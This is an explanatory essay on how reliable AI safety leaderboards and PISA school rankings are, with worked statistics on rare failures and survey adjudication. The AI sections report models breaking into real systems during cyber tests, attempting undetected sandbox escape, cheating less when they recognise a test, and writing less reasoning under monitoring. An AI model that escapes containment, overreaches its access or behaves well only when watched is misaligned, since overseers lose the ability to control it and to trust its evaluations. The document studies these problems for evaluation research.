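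GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. So a model can get a nearly perfect score on Tier 4 and still fail on most open problems. The two scores are compatible because every Tier 4 problem was chosen for having a checkable answer and someone had already solved it within a few weeks, while Thomas Bloom picked the Erdős problems because they looked especially hard and interesting. FrontierMath's saturation reflects real ability at difficult mathematics with known answers, but it is a poor guide to how often a model will solve problems that mathematicians haven't.

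Solutions to the Erdős problems can also enter later models' training data once they are published. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, many in OpenAI's release. To guard against contamination, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes dropping any problem whose solution was published before a new model's training cutoff and comparing all the models on the remaining problems.

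## What changes when a leaderboard ranks safety?

Unlike a mathematics benchmark, which counts correct answers, a safety benchmark usually counts how often a model does something harmful. A good model should almost never do so, so a few failures can decide its rank. A model may also behave better than usual if it recognizes the test, which has no close equivalent in school testing.

### Grading models and grading companies

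AILuminate and the AI Safety Index are both public safety rankings, but they assess different things. MLCommons' AILuminate tests what models write. For the AI Safety Index, the non-profit Future of Life Institute has experts grade the companies that build the models.

AILuminate's prompts cover twelve categories of hazard. According to *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons uses a set of other AI models to identify replies that break the benchmark's written rules. Each test consists of one request and one reply, so MLCommons leaves out hazards that develop only over a longer conversation. It has 12,000 prompts for practice and keeps another 12,000 secret for official grading, which makes contamination less likely.

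Most of the five grades depend on a comparison with reference models that anyone can obtain. A model is "good" if it breaks the rules 0.5 to 1.5 times as often as the reference, and "very good" if it does so less than half as often. It is "excellent" if it breaks them in fewer than 0.1% of its replies. If the reference breaks the rules 1% of the time, a model needs fewer than 60 violations in 12,000 replies to be "very good" and fewer than 12 to be "excellent".

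MLCommons warns that a good grade means low risk compared with the reference, "not that it is risk free". Every new model could eventually beat an old reference, just as every state beat an old national average on the American tests. Refusals also help a model's safety grade, whereas they hurt its score on a capability benchmark. A model that declined all 12,000 prompts would break no rules and get the top grade.

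The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies against an absolute standard, and none of them does very well. For this fourth edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to give each company a score between 0 and 4.3.

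| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | no |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | no |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | no |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | no |

Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on safety benchmarks. Most of the others concern what a company has written down, promised or disclosed. One gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The institute itself organized that statement, and someone who disagrees with the policy could reasonably object to counting the endorsement in a safety grade.

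### What happens when a company won't take part

MLCommons chooses which models to test, but companies can opt out. It lists three models that qualified for its French-language results but don't appear in them, one each from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, because their makers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. The list doesn't show which reason applied to which company, or whether any of them had seen its grade first. It is still more informative than a PISA table, where a country that withdraws its data doesn't appear.

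A company can decline to answer the AI Safety Index survey, but it can't opt out of the index. The survey asks about matters that companies often don't publish, such as outside testing and whistleblowing policies. If a company doesn't answer, the experts have to grade it on public information.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to fill in a survey about it, but not answering can also lower a grade directly, because answering is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing area. If the experts had weighted those ten equally, going from the worst to the best mark for answering would change the overall score by about 0.07 points (4.3 ÷ 60). Z.ai, which answered, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which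 didn't.

A gap of 0.01 wouldn't mean much anyway. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't calculate a standard error. If seven experts graded an area and their marks typically differed from the average by half a point, the standard error for that area would be about 0.2.

xAI answered for the previous edition but not for this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The experts found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. It may not have one, or it may have one that it didn't describe. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official statements are true. By the standards of a school survey, the response rate is also low. It was five out of eight in the winter 2025 edition, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*,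 and is now five out of nine.

### How a few failures decide a safety score

Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 mathematics problems and gives a harmful reply to 5 of 500 dangerous requests. If a tester drops five failures from each set, the mathematics score rises only from 80.0% to 80.8%, but the rate of harmful replies falls from 1% to zero.

Even with nothing missing, the 1% is imprecise. The usual standard error works badly for such small numbers, but an exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 0.3% to 2.3%.

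A result of zero also has a margin of error. If a model fails at a rate *p* and the tests are independent:

chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests = (1 − *p*)^*n*

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no failures in 495 tests can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below 0.6%. In the example, dropping the five failures would therefore appear to rule out the 1% rate the tester observed.

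Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations. A tester who runs 1,000 has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then have a million conversations a day with the model, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times daily.

AILuminate has enough prompts to detect fairly rare violations, but a few violations can still decide whether a model gets the top grade. A model with 8 violations in 12,000 replies has a rate of 0.07% and would be graded "excellent", but the confidence interval of 0.03% to 0.13% includes rates too high for that grade. The models that judge the replies can also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag one harmless reply in a thousand, a perfectly safe model would get 12 violations on average and miss the top grade about half the time.

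Failures may be concentrated in a few situations, but these calculations treat them as evenly spread across the tests. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 test records found three incidents. The search had missed another set of records, which contained a fourth. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a search that left out that partner's tests would have found none.

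Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. That is reassuring about those records, but in most of them the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything. A very low rate across millions of ordinary tasks is weak evidence of what a model will do in the few where it could cause serious harm.

Expensive tests of complicated tasks usually have far fewer runs. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the challenge that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Forty-three runs were enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to rule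 out one that occurs in 1% of runs, because a model with that failure rate would have a 65% chance of completing all 43 without a failure.

The treatment of refusals can also change a safety result considerably. In a later AISI test, a model tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach, without setting off an alarm. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in only about 16% of them all. Someone worried about a model that has decided to escape needs the 45%. For someone who wants to know how often an instruction to escape would work, 16% is the better figure. (AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, in the weakest of its sandboxes.)

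### When a safety score mostly measures ability

A model can also rise on a safety leaderboard simply because it has become more capable. "Safetywashing", a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, uses that term for presenting such gains as progress in safety.

*Safetywashing* (2024) combined dozens of models' results on ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning, into one capability score, using the weighted average that best captured how the models differed. It then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's scores followed the capability score. Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. TruthfulQA, for example, consists of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, and a model that knows more tends to repeat fewer of them.

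If the correlation is 0.8, capability accounts for about 64% of the variation in the safety scores (0.8²). A company could then climb the safety ranking by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. But on tests of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, more capable models looked more dangerous.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models give fewer false answers, their users are better off, whatever the reason. But the score can't show that a company's safety research worked. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would also have a low correlation.

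The models in the study are now old, but more recent results from Anthropic show a similar pattern, at least within one company. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a system card is the report a company publishes on its tests of a new model), Anthropic reports that the model improved on its predecessor on most measures of alignment, which is roughly how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend, but fell short of the company's more capable models. One exception to the pattern is Mythos 5, which, according to Anthropic, did slightly worse than an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in the same kind of assessment. A few models from one company can't show whether capability caused the better scores, because Anthropic may also have put more safety work into its best models.

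### Students who don't try

PISA also has a problem with behaviour under test. Its students get no grade, so some may not try hard, and the share who don't may differ between countries.

In *Measuring Success in Education*, Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2019) tested this by giving students in the United States and Shanghai a short mathematics exam made up of old PISA questions. Just before it started, some of the American students received $25 and learned that they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. Students in Shanghai got a similar offer in Chinese currency. Nobody had time to study, so any improvement had to come from effort during the exam.

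The money made no clear difference in Shanghai, but the American students who were offered it attempted more questions, especially near the end of the test, and got more of them right. Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same increase in effort would have added 22 to 24 points to the American mathematics score in PISA 2012 and moved the country from 36th place to 19th.

That new rank assumes that students in every other country would try exactly as hard as before. If payment also raised scores in France and Britain, the United States would gain fewer places. The experiment also took place in only a few schools. But it gives good reason to think that part of the gap between Shanghai and the United States reflected effort. Even a fraction of 22 points is large compared with most differences between countries next to each other in the ranking.

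Low effort seems to be a growing problem. In the latest PISA results, hasty reading rose to 9%. If 9% of a country's students rushed and each lost 50 points by doing so, the country's average would be 4.5 points too low. But some of those students are probably weak readers who gave up, and they would gain less by slowing down.

Lack of effort makes a student's score too low. Trying harder can't give students mathematical knowledge they don't have, so the score is at least a rough minimum for what they can do. A safety score doesn't provide such a minimum, because it will be too high if a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Users will then see worse behaviour than the testers did.

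### Models that recognize a test

Models now commonly recognize when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

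Considering the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model takes to be tests, and *b* the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. If it misbehaves at a rate *h*₁ when it thinks it is in a test and *h*₀ when it doesn't, then:

misbehaviour in use − misbehaviour in tests = (*a* − *b*) × (*h*₀ − *h*₁)

A model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested has no gap between its behavior in tests and in real use, even if it recognizes every test. A model that is bad at telling tests from real use also has little or no gap, even if it would behave differently when it knew it was being tested.

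*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives some idea of what *h*₀ and *h*₁ might be. The task was designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

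If Fable 5.2 recognized 90% of tests and mistook 10% of real tasks for tests, then with those cheating rates it would cheat in 9.7% of tests and 31.3% of real tasks. These figures only illustrate the formula, since the experiment used a single artificial task and peralice calls the results tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some runs without the extra line, in which case the true effect would be larger.

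On peralice's wider benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a coding task whose exploitable flaws were accidental, and peralice's impression was that, outside recognizable traps, it lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. If that's right, a leaderboard made up of recognizable traps would have shown Fable 5.2 with a large lead in honesty that didn't hold on other tasks.

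OpenAI has found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for raised its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered it. The models with the largest gaps also guessed the purpose wrongly most often.

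These results are compatible with peralice's. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned a benchmark of agents' behaviour, so it revealed some of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. A model that guesses the purpose correctly can give the testers what they want, but a wrong guess may lead it, for example, to ignore a warning because it thinks the test is about finishing the task.

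A model can also mistake reality for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as strong evidence of a problem even if the model thought nothing was real. That seems right, because a model that makes this mistake in a test can also make it in use.

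Evaluation awareness can therefore push scores in either direction, depending on the model and the test. This makes it harder to correct for than students' lack of effort, which testers know lowers scores.

### How developers respond

AI companies acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In March, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness had influenced the results of some alignment tests. In June, Anthropic said that Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to tell tests from real use, but that this had shown "only modest behavioral effects" so far. The March and June statements may both be true, since an effect can be real and still small for a given model.

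Anthropic looks for awareness inside the model as well as in what it writes, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. For Mythos 5.2, its tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the records from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card doesn't report whether those choices made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. The 43% gives some indication of how often awareness matters, but readers also need the difference between *h*₀ and *h*₁ in the formula to adjust the test results.

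Another response is to make tests look more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, describes taking recent conversations with real users, removing identifying details, keeping the beginning of each one unchanged and letting the new model write the next reply. These conversations contain fewer signs of a test because real people wrote the requests. They also reflect what users ask for, which AILuminate's hazardous prompts aren't designed to do.

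Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether public ones could be used instead. It took about 100,000 conversations from a public collection called WildChat and had five of its models write new replies. Another model checked the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with their best estimates from real use. OpenAI warns that people now use AI differently, so old conversations may miss newer failures. The sample is also small for very rare behaviour, since something that happens once in 100,000 conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

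OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and use. Monitoring can catch behaviour the tests missed, and companies do revise their judgements after incidents. After the break-ins, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

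But monitoring is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than expected. One of these is that models usually write down their reasoning, where a monitor can read it. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires a long chain of reasoning.

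## Who checks the countries' results, and do the checks work?

A government that takes part in PISA runs the test in its own schools, much as an AI company tests its own models. In PISA, though, outsiders pick the schools, watch some of the test sessions and decide whether the data are good enough to publish. These checks are fairly good at detecting problems but much worse at preventing them, and a country that fails them usually stays in the ranking with an asterisk next to its name.

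### Who does what

The PISA Governing Board, made up of the 38 OECD countries plus Brazil and Thailand, sets the programme's priorities and oversees the work. The OECD Secretariat, the organization's staff, manages PISA and writes the international reports. Contractors do most of the technical work and report to the Board through the Secretariat. The Australian Council for Educational Research coordinates this work, and Westat, an American research company, draws the sample of schools.

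Each participant also sets up a national centre. It uses the contractors' software to draw students from the chosen schools, trains the people who run the test sessions, and marks the written answers that a computer can't score. Under the OECD's technical standards, those running a session shouldn't be related to any of the students in it or teach them a tested subject, and they must read the same script word for word. National centres may reward students for turning up, but not for their scores.

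Quality monitors visit some of the schools to see whether all this happens. The head of the national centre nominates them, but the contractors employ them and choose which sessions they visit. That seems a sensible compromise, since monitors need to know the local language and schools but shouldn't depend on the national centre for their pay.

Monitors make only ten visits in each country, and five in each additional region that has its own results. If something is wrong in a tenth of a country's schools, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten random visits will all miss it. Monitors also watch only the test itself, not the decisions about who takes it. In Catalonia, a monitor could have watched a faultless session in a school that had excluded a quarter of its sampled students.

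### How adjudication works

Adjudication is the review that decides what happens to a country's data. It has five main steps:

1. During testing, the contractors collect sampling forms and the monitors' reports. If they notice a problem, they are supposed to contact the national centre immediately.
2. The national centre sends in its data within eight weeks of the last test. The contractors check the exclusion and response rates, the translations and how consistently the markers scored written answers.
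3. If too many schools or students are missing, the country usually has to compare those who took part with the full sample, using other information such as earlier test results. This is a non-response bias analysis.
4. The PISA Adjudication Group, which consists of PISA's technical advisers and a sampling referee, looks at all the evidence together and recommends what to do. It takes account of events that the national centre couldn't control, such as a strike or a pandemic.
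5. The OECD settles any remaining disagreement between the country and the contractors. If the data have technical anomalies, the Governing Board discusses them with the country and makes the final decision on whether to include them.

The standards don't say which penalty should follow from which failure, and past decisions vary widely.

| Case | Problem | What the OECD did |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 2025 | 7.9% exclusion rate | Accepted the results for all comparisons |
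| United States, 2025 | Too many exclusions, too few schools and students taking part | Published the scores with an asterisk |
| Albania, 2025 | No small schools | Published the scores with an asterisk, but no trends |
| Spain, 2018 (reading only) | Implausibly fast answers | Held the scores back until July 2020 |
| Catalonia, 2025 | 23.2% exclusion rate | Left the region out of its separate regional results |

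The OECD can also remove part of a country's data. In 2015 it found that markers in Kazakhstan had been too lenient, and dropped the answers they had marked.

Scotland's response rate shows how much can depend on how pupils are classified. According to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, 80.1% of pupils took part, just over the minimum of 80%. But only 3,066 of the 4,546 pupils sampled took the test, which is 67%. Most of the difference comes from the 16% of sampled pupils whom Scotland counted as excluded or ineligible, and who are left out of the response rate. Many were counted this way because they had moved to another school or college.

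Scotland listed 4.4% of the sample as "ineligible for unknown reasons". If those pupils had counted as absent, the response rate would have been about 76% by a simple unweighted count, and Scotland would have missed the standard. They may really have been ineligible, but it is odd that a country can pass by a tenth of a point while the reasons for 200 missing pupils are unknown.

Because the rate was so close to the limit, statisticians compared the pupils who took part with everyone eligible in the sample. Those who took part had slightly better earlier results, and 14% of them received free school meals, compared with 16% of the full group. The differences were small, so accepting Scotland's results was reasonable. The Adjudication Group also invited Scotland and the contractors to look for ways to limit exclusions next time.

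### What an asterisk means

The OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025* puts an asterisk next to six countries where "one or more PISA sampling standards were not met": Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States.

Some countries without an asterisk also missed the standards. Spain, for example, excluded 7.9% of its students, above the 5% limit. The Scottish Government reports that around a quarter of all adjudicated entities exceeded that limit, which must be more than 20, given 91 countries and economies plus the separate regions. An asterisk therefore shows that the OECD considered a country's problems serious enough for a warning, not just that the country broke a rule.

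New Zealand's education minister, Stanford (2026), acknowledged in *Results stabilise but more work to do* that only 52% of the selected schools and 76% of the selected students took part. According to the bias analysis described by the New Zealand Ministry of Education (2026) in *PISA 2025: What is PISA?*, the schools that took part represented the country well, but the students were slightly stronger than average. The ministry found a similar bias in 2022, so New Zealand's trend is probably more reliable than its rank.

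New Zealand has since passed a law that makes selected schools take part. Norway's experience suggests this will help with only part of the problem. Participation was already compulsory for the 286 Norwegian schools in the sample, according to the University of Oslo's *Informasjon om PISA-undersøkelsen våren 2025* (2025), and Norway still has an asterisk. A law can make schools take part, but some of their students may still be excluded or stay at home.

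In Albania, nobody contacted schools with fewer than 21 eligible students, so none took part. The OECD estimates in its country note that this is unlikely to have biased the scores by more than 7.3% of a standard deviation, or about 7 points if the standard deviation is 100. It still refused to compare Albania's scores with those of earlier rounds.

The possible bias in the American scores is larger, yet the OECD compares those scores with earlier rounds. It is stricter with Albania because statistical adjustment can't fully correct for a type of school that is completely absent. That distinction is fair, but for a reader who wants to know how far off a score might be, the size of the bias matters more than its cause.

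### How wrong could the American scores be?

The United States missed three standards because too few schools took part, too few students in those schools took the test, and schools excluded too many students. According to the OECD's country note, the final sample was 4,625 students in 144 schools. The minimum in the technical standards is 6,300 students and 150 schools.

The OECD then calculated best and worst cases. Missing schools could have moved the scores by up to 15.4% of a standard deviation in either direction, and missing students, separately, by up to 15.9%. On a scale with a standard deviation of 100, those are about 15 and 16 points. The OECD concluded that it couldn't rule out bias or determine its most likely direction.

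The reported American score in science is 502, and an error of 16 points would change the country's rank a great deal. At 518 the United States would have been ahead of the United Kingdom, and at 486 it would have been just behind Lithuania, which came 22nd. If both kinds of bias were at their worst and in the same direction, the error would be about 31 points, and the true score could be as low as 471, well below the OECD average of 482.

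These extremes are very unlikely, however. More than 20% of students were missing. If the share was just above 20%, a bias of 15.9 points would require an average gap of almost 80 points between them and the others, or about four years of schooling. The gap would be smaller if more students were missing. Some students who skip a test are four years behind, but the average one probably isn't.

In Scotland and New Zealand, statisticians found that the students who took part were slightly stronger than the full group. If American teenagers are similar, missing students made the US scores a little too high. The effect of missing schools is harder to guess.

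In reading, the United States scored 490 and the OECD average was 461, so either source of bias at its worst would still leave the United States ahead. The 14-point fall in the American reading score since 2022 is also probably real. A change in the sample could explain it in principle, but Sawchuk (2026), in *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*, points out that the average across OECD countries fell by the same amount and that separate American tests of younger students show declines too. The exact American rank of 13th is much less certain.

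The United States also failed to give the background questionnaire to more than 40% of the students who took the test. Decisions by individual states caused about half of this gap. The rest had other causes, such as a national suspension of the questionnaire while some schools were testing. Chalkbeat's *U.S. moves up in PISA test score rankings* reports that the US Education Department acknowledged a month-long pause in PISA activity in spring 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting staff and contracts at the department's research arm. Department officials didn't say whether the cuts caused the pause. The missing questionnaires didn't change anyone's score, but they prevented the OECD from comparing rich and poor American students.

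### When Spanish students answered too fast

In 2018 Spain met all the technical standards, but the OECD held back its reading scores because of a problem in the part of the test that measures reading fluency. In this part, students see simple sentences, such as "Airplanes are made of dogs", and decide whether each one makes sense. The computer records how long they take.

Some Spanish students responded to more than 20 of these sentences in a total of less than 25 seconds, often giving the same answer every time, which is too fast for anyone to have read them. In its annex on Spain, the OECD said a large number of students had responded in a way that was "obviously not representative" of how well they could read. According to the OECD's *PISA 2018 in Spain*, mathematics and science seemed less affected.

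The OECD announced the decision on 19 November 2019, about a year and a half after the tests and two weeks before it published everyone else's results. It had found no technical errors or manipulation, and Spain agreed to the delay. The OECD left Spain out of the OECD reading average.

According to *What happened with PISA 2018 in Spain*, a later study of students' response times, the OECD published the scores on 23 July 2020 with a short investigation, which suggested that the timing of the test might have been partly to blame. Some regions had moved important school exams forward, close to PISA, and students may have been in no mood for another test. Spain's reading score was 477, down from 496 in 2015. The OECD warned that it might not be fully comparable with other scores.

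The OECD deserves credit for looking beyond its own rules and noticing that the answers made no sense, even though Spain had followed the procedures. But the students' haste had probably made Spain's score too low, so the government had little reason to object to the delay. A country with a suspiciously high score would have more reason to resist. In the same round, the OECD accepted Sweden's results even though Sweden had excluded 11% of its students from the test.

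### What outsiders can check

The OECD releases PISA's database for free on the day it publishes the results. Anyone with the right training can then recalculate the scores, and some researchers have found problems that the official checks didn't address.

Svend Kreiner and Karl Bang Christensen, two statisticians at the University of Copenhagen, used these data to test the statistical model behind the rankings. PISA's model at the time assumed that a question was equally hard, relative to the other questions, in every country. If question 5 was harder than question 6 in Japan, it should have been harder by the same amount in Denmark. In *Analyses of Model Fit and Robustness* (2014), they examined the 2006 reading test and found very strong evidence against this assumption.

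They then looked at how much the ranking depended on which questions they counted. Tes reported in 2013 that, by Kreiner's calculations, Canada could have ranked anywhere from 2nd to 25th in reading, Japan from 8th to 40th and the United Kingdom from 14th to 30th.

The OECD and its contractors replied that no model fits perfectly and that Kreiner had got such wide ranges by using small groups of questions. A simple calculation shows why the second point matters. Suppose each question is typically 30 points easier or harder for a country than its overall score would suggest. If these differences are independent, the error in the country's average is:

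error = 30 / √(number of questions)

The error is 5.7 points with all 28 reading questions from 2006 and 10.6 points with only eight, so small groups of questions make the ranking look less stable than it is. But even 5.7 points would be nearly three times the usual standard error of 2 points, which doesn't include this source of uncertainty. Both errors depend on the assumed 30 points, so the real error could be smaller or larger.

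In 2015 the OECD changed its model to allow a question to have a different difficulty in a country where it clearly works differently from elsewhere. This deals with part of the criticism, but each question given its own difficulty in a country leaves fewer questions for comparing that country with the others.

Open data are less useful for studying students who didn't take the test, because the database has no answers from them. John Jerrim could calculate how Canada's 2015 rank would change under various assumptions about its missing students, but he couldn't tell which assumption was right. He told Tes, in *Sampling issues cast doubt on Canada's Pisa performance*, that the problem could "substantially undermine the Canadian results", but it could also turn out to be minor.

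### How TIMSS and PIRLS treat shortfalls

The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), which runs TIMSS and PIRLS, has similar rules. It wants at least 85% of schools and 85% of students to take part, or a combined rate of 75%, and it tries to keep exclusions below 5%. Its tables give readers much more information than PISA's single asterisk because they use different symbols for different problems. One symbol shows that a country met the participation target only with replacement schools, and another that it didn't meet the target at all. Other notes give ranges for how much of the target population a country covered.

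The IEA has sometimes gone further and separated countries in the table itself. In the first TIMSS results, from 1995, it listed countries that had missed the participation guidelines, such as Australia and the Netherlands, in their own block below the main ranking. Because of the pandemic, 14 countries in PIRLS 2021 tested their students at the start of the fifth year of school instead of the end of the fourth. The IEA listed these countries separately too, because their students were older.

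A separate block is harder to overlook than an asterisk, which journalists will usually leave out when they copy PISA's list. If the doubtful scores are in a separate block, a journalist who copies the main list will leave them out. But a country with a minor problem may then be dropped from comparisons in which its score would have been useful.

### Governments oversee their own test

The governments that PISA ranks also pay for it and sit on its Governing Board. In Canada, a federal department funded the 2025 round. The Board's chair came from Australia, and its vice-chairs from Japan, Brazil and Spain. The OECD also thanks participating countries for their comments on drafts of the main report. Governments may notice mistakes about their own schools, but commenting also gives them some influence over how the OECD presents their results.

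Companies can also have two roles. According to the US government's *PISA 2025 Field Test Recruitment Materials*, Westat administers PISA in the United States. It also draws PISA's school samples internationally, so it has one contract to help a country take part and another to help make sure countries follow the sampling rules. The separate Adjudication Group reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

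There is little sign that Board members escape criticism, since five of the six countries with an asterisk in 2025 are members. The more serious concern is that criticism has few consequences. In 2003 the OECD left the United Kingdom out of its main comparisons because too few schools and pupils had taken part. About 64% of the schools first selected had agreed to participate. In 2025 the figure for New Zealand was 52%, and it stayed in the ranking. The OECD may have had better evidence about New Zealand's missing schools, but it looks more lenient than it used to be.

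Asterisks don't seem to make countries improve quickly either. Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States also had them in 2022. American participation was already a problem in 2012. *International and U.S. Response Rates*, from the US government's education statistics centre (NCES), shows that only 139 of 207 eligible schools agreed to take part that year. The weighted rate was 67%, and the United States had to carry out a bias analysis then as well.

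The checks also come too late to repair most of the damage. The contractors noticed the exclusions in Catalonia while testing was still going on, but nobody acted on their warning in time. When the Adjudication Group reviewed the 2025 data in February 2026, it could recommend a warning or leave a result out, but it couldn't send anyone back to test the missing students under the same conditions. When the results came out in September, the OECD still listed the technical report, which has a full chapter on adjudication, as "forthcoming", so journalists had the ranking before they could read the detailed reasons for doubting parts of it.

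### What happens to the asterisks

Many of them wouldn't have looked. K-12 Dive reported that the United States had come 13th in reading and science and 27th in mathematics, without mentioning the warning. Sawchuk's long Education Week article also left it out, even though it had a section on how to interpret PISA results. Both publications are written for people who work in education, so one can't blame a general reader for missing the problem.

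The Associated Press did better, putting a one-sentence warning straight after the American rankings (Lurye, 2026, *Parents see themselves more as a client of the school*). But Lurye wrote that the United States hadn't met standards for "a large enough sample", which makes it sound as if the sample was just too small. The bigger problem was that nobody knew how the missing schools and students differed from the rest. Chalkbeat explained the warning properly and quoted the OECD's conclusion about bias.

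Governments have less excuse, because they learn of the problems first. CMEC's *OECD REPORT RANKS CANADIAN STUDENTS AMONG TOP PERFORMERS GLOBALLY IN SCIENCE* (2026), a press release from Canada's provincial education ministers, mentions possible bias only near the end, where it advises care with the data from seven of the ten provinces. More than nine in ten Canadians live in those seven, so the warning applies to nearly the whole result in the headline. New Zealand's minister was more candid. Her press release gave the participation rates and said the results might look better than those of a fully representative sample.

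## Which safeguards from school testing would work for AI evaluation?

PISA's rules bind countries because their governments have agreed to them. AI companies have made no similar agreement with the people who run leaderboards, so a rule that works for PISA may fail for AI because nobody can enforce it. But government bodies and private auditors now test AI models too, and they could apply some of these rules.

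### Who tests AI models now

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, often before release, and its hacking challenge in July 2026 exposed serious misbehaviour by Claude Mythos 5. But the institute depends on companies for early access and can't stop a release.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this year. On 5 May 2026 it made voluntary agreements with several leading developers to see models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, also voluntary, that added a government review before release and classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security,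 Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to allow up to 30 days for the review.

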